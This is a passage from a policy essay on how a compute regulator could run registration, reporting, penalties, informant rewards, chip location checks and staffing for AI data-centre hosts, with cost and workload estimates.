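The regulator will also receive reports from hosts whose customers can't explain a contradiction in their certificates. Banks have sent governments similar reports for decades, and the main lesson is that a regulator can get far too many of them.

American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of large American banks by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents them, found that a median of 4 per cent of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. Europol estimated in 2017 that authorities investigated about 10 per cent of European reports further. These figures understate the reports' value, because investigators also search old reports when they open a new case, but they suggest that most reports get little attention when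 they arrive.

Banks over-report because they can face huge fines for missing a criminal, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. Előd Takáts's *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) shows that raising the fine for missed reports can leave the government with less useful information, because banks report nearly everything and the serious cases become harder to find.

A regulator of a few hundred hosts can avoid this. Suppose it oversees 300 hosts, with an average of two customers each large enough to need a certificate. If 5 per cent of those 600 customers left their host with an unresolved contradiction each year, the regulator would receive 30 reports. It could read every one, telephone the host the same day and later tell it whether the report was useful, feedback that banks seldom get.

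The good-faith protection suggested earlier would give hosts much less reason to report defensively. The regulator should also send back reports that do not identify a specific contradiction, since a host could otherwise protect itself by reporting all its customers every month.

### Penalties and rewards

Most unregistered hosts will probably be unaware of the duty or unsure whether it applies to them. The first letter should give them 30 days to register without a fine. After that, a daily fine based on capacity would encourage them to register quickly. At $1,000 per megawatt, a 60-megawatt site would pay $60,000 a day.

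Deliberate concealment needs a much larger penalty. Suppose a customer offers the host an extra 10 per cent on the $175 million contract from the earlier example, or $17.5 million, to stay off the register. If the regulator catches one such host in four, the fine has to exceed $70 million before concealment loses money on average.

A small fixed maximum fine would achieve little. California's SB 53 limits fines on developers to $1 million per violation, roughly what 20,000 H100s earn in a day at $2 an hour each. Fines based on turnover scale better with the size of the business. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose models. The UK bill, as introduced, allowed up to £17 million or 4 per cent for the most serious breaches. But a new company with a single building may have almost no turnover,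 so the law should count the turnover of the whole corporate group and keep a high fixed maximum as an alternative.

The threat of losing access to chips could deter a host more than a fine would, and the November export rule already relies on that threat. A registration law could apply the same pressure before a host breaks the law. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare this kind of enforcement to payroll tax, which employers withhold before workers receive their wages. Here, the equivalent would be requiring sellers to check a buyer's registration number before delivering a large order.

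This would find many unregistered hosts automatically, although it would miss second-hand chips and those that Google and Amazon make for themselves. A country without chipmakers could check the number at customs. Refusing new chips to a host that filed a form a week late would be excessive, so the regulator should reserve this penalty for hosts that lie or ignore repeated letters.

Informants can reveal sites that don't appear in any of these records. For example, an electrician may know that a supposed warehouse is full of accelerators. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would reward people who report export violations. According to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, an informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. The bill would also ban employers from retaliating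 and use fines to pay for the programme. It will lapse in January 2027 unless the House passes it, which the House does not appear to have done.

A compute regulator should change two features of this design. The bill would give the Bureau of Industry and Security 60 days to open an investigation after a credible report, but the eight-week run in the earlier examples would be over by then. Also, an informant who exposed a shell company with no assets would get nothing, because the reward depends on the money collected. A modest guaranteed payment, made once the regulator had confirmed the information, would solve this.

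### Chip location checks

The Chip Security Act would make the US Commerce Department require safeguards against the diversion of advanced chips sent abroad. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, after Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. Her sources were anonymous, and Congress had not yet released or passed the final text. The Act still seemed likely to become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century.

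*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March. The bill would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site, so the department could choose inspections instead of electronic tracking. The department would also have to require reports when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of a prohibited country, or when there was evidence of tampering.

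Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled audit. The quoted text neither forbids nor requires surprise visits by the department. The most useful provision for a compute regulator would let the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, though Rehman regrets that this is optional. The record would provide much of the buyer-by-buyer list needed for the reconciliation, at least outside the United States.

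Nvidia said on 30 November that cloud companies outside the US that specialise in AI chips, known as neoclouds, must install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses server data and the time messages take to travel to locate chips. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply comes back within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

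Nvidia's software can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That could show that a chip in Malaysia has not gone to China, but not which of several neighbouring data centres holds it. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that a chip's location does not show who is using it. The software can confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and newer chips are genuine, but apparently cannot do this for H100s.

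Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* counts worldwide. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has not announced penalties for customers who refuse to comply.

The chip industry had called the Act's mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A former congressman repeats this in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) and compares the bill with the satellite export rules of 1998, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. Buyers who dislike tracking might similarly turn to Huawei. That risk is real, but Nvidia's announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for customers who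 cooperate. It is still uncertain whether tracking works against customers who try to deceive it. Ansari suggests the realistic standard that hardware should reveal tampering rather than make it impossible. The regulator could then visit when a chip stopped replying.

### Staff and skills

A scheme with 300 registered sites would receive 600 capacity returns a year. Handling them at half a day each would take 300 working days. If the regulator also received 100 notices of large runs and 30 reports from hosts, and spent two days on each notice and ten on each report, that would add 500 days. Inspecting one site in ten, with 15 days of staff time per visit, would add another 450. At 200 working days per person, this work would take just over six people. Three more could work full time on grid records, chip sales and satellite images, bringing the total to just over nine. With lawyers, managers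 and someone to secure the files, the regulator would need 15 to 20 people.

The inspection rate of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) provides a rough check on the estimate above. Its 280 or so inspectors make about 3,000 visits a year, or about 11 each. At that rate, 30 visits would take three inspectors, compared with a little over two in the estimate. The lower figure seems reasonable because nuclear inspectors have to account for dangerous material, while compute inspectors would mostly count servers and read labels. Visiting every site each year would take more than 20 inspectors.

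The regulator may find skilled staff harder to obtain than funding. It needs an electrical engineer who knows data centres, someone who has run a large cluster, and an analyst who can trace chips through customs records and shell companies. AI companies pay such people very well. Learning to interpret satellite images takes years, but the regulator could borrow analysts from another agency or commission the work from an organisation that sells custom research, such as Epoch AI.

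Eighteen employees would cost $3.6 million a year if each cost $200,000. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so buying two per site at $2,000 each would add $1.2 million. Hosts could cover both with an annual fee of $16,000 per site.
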